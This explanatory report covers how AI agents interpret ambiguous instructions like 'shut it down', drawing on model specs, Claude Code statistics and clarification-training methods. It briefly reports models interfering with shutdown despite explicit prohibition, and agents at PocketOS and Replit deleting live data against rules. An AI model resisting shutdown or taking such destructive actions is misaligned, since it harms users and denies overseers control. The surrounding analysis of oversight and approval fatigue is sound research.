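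Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. The researchers had expected the reverse. An operator who puts a shutdown rule in the system prompt should therefore test it there, because the same words may work less well there than in a user's message.

The two sets of results are compatible. Unclear priority explains the resistance that Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined, because the resistance disappeared when they made the priority clear. It doesn't explain the cases in which the model interfered even though Palisade had explicitly prohibited it.

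## Developers' rules and training methods

Developers try to correct these failings with written rules for how their models should read instructions, and with training that rewards useful questions. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its counterpart for GPT models, on 29 October 2026.

The two documents differ in style. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies want much the same behaviour when instructions are unclear.

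### Reading the instruction

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. OpenAI wants GPT to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and to consider other evidence of what the person wants. Some of that evidence comes from earlier conversations and stored memories, the subject of a new subsection described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under either company's guidance, an agent would have misread "shut it down" if it deleted the payments servers during a one-hour fault, or "reduce exposure" if it changed how it measured exposure, as JPMorgan's traders nearly did.

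OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT should point out what a person may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. If a fund manager wants to sell everything today, the agent should mention the probable extra cost, then sell if the manager still wants to.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. If it's unclear whether the person has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies, while considering how much time has passed. So in the earlier example, where a manager rules out selling bonds at nine o'clock and sends a new target at eleven, the agent probably still shouldn't sell bonds.

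The agent can follow this rule only if the nine o'clock message is still in its context. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model still has. A restriction that must last is safer in the agent's standing instructions than in the chat.

### Asking and pausing

The 2025 edition lists misunderstanding a task among the ways a model can cause harm. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user, and to ask questions as appropriate. This is close to asking only when the answer could change what the agent does.

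According to Mowshowitz's summary of the 2026 edition, GPT should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question, seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. A written answer can easily cover several meanings, for example by giving the figures for both 2018 and 2019. An agent can't stop a service both now and tonight, though refusing new payments comes close to satisfying both readings.

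Neither company wants an agent to ask about everything. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* said agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it asks Claude to look for ways to put a question to someone, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It also asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, and considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

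For "shut it down", the two documents come close to giving a procedure. The agent would refuse new payments, send its question, prepare for a restart while it waits, and stop again before deleting anything. But it can't tell from either document whether the operator meant noon or 22:00, or how long pending payments may take to clear.

"Reduce exposure" leaves more to judgement. Selling shares isn't destructive in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic's advice about pausing doesn't clearly apply. In 2025, OpenAI asked for extra care with tool calls whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A fund can reverse a sale by buying the shares back, but it might lose $1,000 or $250,000 doing so, and OpenAI doesn't specify how hard a reversal must be to count as "difficult". The instruction also leaves open how much to sell and whether to hedge instead.

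Both companies want the agent to be open about its decisions. OpenAI's definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. So an agent that decides to sell over a week should tell the manager, though it has to judge for itself how long to wait for an objection.

OpenAI has also demoted the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, to a user-level rule, which an operator can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change. But OpenAI has also added a root-level rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database after wrongly assuming that its command would affect only a test environment.

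Much of this openness is deliberate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to decide difficult cases. Deleting everything on a desktop is plainly wrong, but a competent engineer could hesitate between stopping a service now and stopping it tonight. Better examples would help with such cases, but a general document can't include details like what time a particular company pays its salaries.

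The documents are also statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions this limitation before discussing any of the rules.

### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic published figures on its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. People apparently stop checking every step as they gain experience and watch for trouble instead.

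When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 per cent were to get approval for an action. When people interrupted Claude Code, they did so 32 per cent of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked a question.

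The figures can't show how often the agent guessed wrong and nobody noticed. They also come from programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. An operator can watch an agent write code and step in when it makes a mistake, but can't do the same with an agent that sells shares in seconds.

### Rewarding a question for its answer

Developers need a way to score a model's questions in order to train it to ask good ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a training method called CIGAsk. In one example, a user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A model relying on prompting alone asked "Could you provide more context?", got the same question reworded, and answered 131,028. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the correct figure,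 73,260.

The reward has three parts:

reward = quality of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain from each question + ambiguity bonus

The first part measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. For the second, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

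If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. A reply that only restates the request adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, so no single question can contribute more than 0.6.

The third part depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which the training data records.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
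|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the rewards in this table, the model should ask when the probability *q* that the request is ambiguous is above one-third. Asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*q*. The other two parts of the reward shift this threshold in practice, but none of the three makes it depend on the consequences of a mistake. The training therefore doesn't reward the model for being more careful when a mistake would delete a database than when it would misread a table.

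In training, the model makes five attempts at each request, and the method strengthens those that score above the group's average. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant. The main tests used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and texts, with 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples. About 16 per cent of the questions are ambiguous. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

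| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
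| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The prompted model asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones, so its questions did not indicate real doubt. The ambiguity bonus mostly taught the model when to ask. Information gain made the questions more useful, and it had a larger effect in a 3-billion-parameter model. Without it, answers after a question were almost worthless in that model.

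The model trained with the full method still asks too often. If the test set has the same share of ambiguous requests as the whole collection, then in every hundred requests the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be needless. The same training worked much better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3 per cent of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so the choice of model may not explain the difference.

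On general-knowledge questions from collections it hadn't trained on, the model replied with a clarifying question between 5.6 and 9.4 per cent of the time. When one user wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month", it replied by requesting the year. It can evidently detect an undefined time in a factual question, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it would detect a missing time for an action.

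### A separate model that asks

Deng and colleagues, whose reward an earlier section mentioned for ignoring how much an answer matters, put the questions in a separate model. This clarifier watches a customer-service agent at work. After each tool call, it can put a question to the customer or stay silent. Its reward is:

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(goal | history, question, reply) − log P(goal | history)]

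The goal is a written statement of what the customer really wants, and *L* is its length in tokens. Asking no question scores zero. A needless question tends to score below zero, because the reply adds distracting material and makes the goal look less likely. Unlike CIGAsk, the method therefore doesn't need anyone to label requests as ambiguous or clear.

Dividing by *L* puts long and short goals on the same scale, but it can make one decisive word count for very little. Suppose the goal is 40 tokens long, and the reply raises the probability of "keep" in "keep the servers" from 0.1 to 0.9. That adds log 9, or 2.2, to the total but only 0.055 to the reward.

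Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 2,676 moments from retail conversations, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and the success rates are averages across the two domains.

| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
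| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent has the customer's full intent | 18.0% | 0 |

The gain amounts to about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. It could hardly have been larger, because the agent failed 82 per cent of the time even when it knew everything the customer wanted. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, whereas a larger, untrained clarifier lowered it slightly. The reward based on a judge's rating did particularly badly on the airline tasks, where success fell to 8 per cent; a well-written question may not elicit useful information.

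The two methods also differ in which model does the scoring. Deng and colleagues let the model in training estimate the probabilities and saw no sign of collapse. When Li and colleagues tried this in CIGAsk with everything else unchanged, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, perhaps because the measure drifted as the model changed. A frozen scorer therefore looks like the safer choice, at least for questions like those in PACIFIC.

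For "shut it down", the order of events is a bigger problem. The clarifier produces a question only after a tool call has returned, which is too late if the first call deletes the servers. A payments company that used such a clarifier would have to run it before any call that is hard to undo.

### Methods that need no training

Most operators reach a model through a commercial service and can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt or add a second agent. Matsnev had agents report doubt about the request separately from doubt about the action, and their questioning improved, as described earlier. Before choosing an action, the agent rates the request on a scale where 0 means fully specified, 0.5 means at least one preference is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent asks for clarification.

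Developers need to test the setting on each model. When Matsnev raised the threshold to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests on which GPT-5.1 asked for clarification fell from 48 per cent to 4 per cent. Even at 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 11 per cent of incomplete shopping requests, while GLM-4.7 did so on 83 per cent.

Agents that reported both kinds of doubt completed 27.0 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 28.6 per cent for agents that reported a single confidence figure. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. With roughly 2,500 runs for each method, a difference this small could also be due to chance.

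A second agent can take over that debate. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster had one agent look for missing information and another write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 per cent of shortened software problems, against 61.2 per cent for one agent doing both jobs. The first agent has no code to write, which may be why it finds more gaps. The split also adds a handover, and the coding agent still has to use the answer it receives.

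### Simulated users and missing penalties

In CIGAsk, the simulated user answers every proper question at once, in under 20 words, so training can't teach the model what to do when an operator is unavailable, such as at night. The model also rarely gets a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tried a weaker simulated user, whose replies matched the intended meaning in only one of eight cases they checked by hand. The model trained with this user apparently learned from the poor replies that asking was of little use. It asked questions about 46 per cent of ambiguous requests instead of 87 per cent, and its answer score fell to 0.677.

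A simulated user can also be too helpful. If it reveals the whole goal when asked "Can you tell me more?", the model is rewarded without learning to ask specific questions. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict user that gave details only in response to a relevant question. Developers could go further and leave some questions unanswered while a simulated clock runs and the fault continues.

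Neither method penalises delay or irreversible harm. If the correct answer is "stop at 22:00 and keep the servers" and the model produces "stop at 22:00 and delete the servers", six of the seven words match, so the answer scores about 0.86 for word overlap. A reward based on expected loss would penalise that mistake far more than stopping ten minutes late. But someone would have to estimate the losses for thousands of training examples, which is presumably one reason developers prefer word overlap.

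### When people approve without reading

A model that learns to ask more often may tire the people it asks. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of the commands may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who has just approved fifty requests in a row expects the next one to be harmless too.

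Suppose an agent sends 40 approval requests a day, one of which would delete live data. An operator who has time to read only ten at random, and approves the rest unread, will approve the deletion three times in four. If the agent sends only eight requests, including that one, the operator can read them all. Operators can reduce the number of requests by limiting what the agent can access, so that it needn't ask about harmless steps. In Anthropic's own use, confining Claude Code to certain files and network addresses cut permission requests by 84 per cent.

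Asking too many questions can hurt an agent's performance even when nobody tires of answering them. As Deng and colleagues increased the number of questions allowed per task, the average success rate rose from about 15 to over 21 per cent, then levelled off or fell. They suspect that the extra conversation distracted the agent.

### Setting defaults as an operator

An operator can settle many of these points before giving an instruction. The sample below uses invented figures and applies when a message doesn't cover the point.

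| Point | "Shut it down" (payments service) | "Reduce exposure" (portfolio) |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Refuse new payments within one minute of reading the message. | Place the first order within 15 minutes, or when the market next opens. |
| Pace | Allow 20 minutes for pending payments to clear, then report any that remain. If customers are being charged twice, hold pending payments instead. | Sell at most $100,000 an hour. |
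| End state | Servers on, refusing payments and ready to restart. | More cash and fewer shares, with no new hedges. |
| Irreversible acts | Delete nothing without a "yes" that names the item. Cancel an access key only if there is evidence that someone has stolen it. | Get a "yes" before selling more than $500,000 in a day, or at 3 per cent below the opening price. |
| Nobody replies | Keep refusing new payments, and telephone the engineer on duty after 15 minutes. | Stop once sales reach $200,000, and telephone the deputy manager after an hour. |

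The notes should also specify who can override each line. Under OpenAI's order of authority, an application developer's instructions outrank its user's. If the company puts its defaults in the developer's message, the agent might still allow 20 minutes for payments to clear after an engineer writes "kill it now". The company could let the engineer on duty override the start time and pace in plain words, but require a second person's approval for anything in the row on irreversible acts.

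Access permissions also need to enforce the rule in that row, because a written rule didn't stop the agent at Replit. An agent that misreads the notes still can't delete servers if its access token doesn't allow it.

Before relying on the defaults, the operator can try them on a copy of the service. One test is to send "shut it down" at noon and again at midnight, and compare the plans the agent announces. Another is to ignore the agent's question and see whether it phones anyone. The operator should repeat both tests after changing the model.

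Records of past questions can supply further defaults. If the operator has accepted the agent's suggestion on some point 30 times out of 30, the agent may no longer need to ask. But the operator should let it stop asking only where a wrong guess would be easy to correct. An operator who disagreed one time in ten would still accept 30 suggestions in a row about 4 per cent of the time, and some of the acceptances may have come from someone who wasn't reading.
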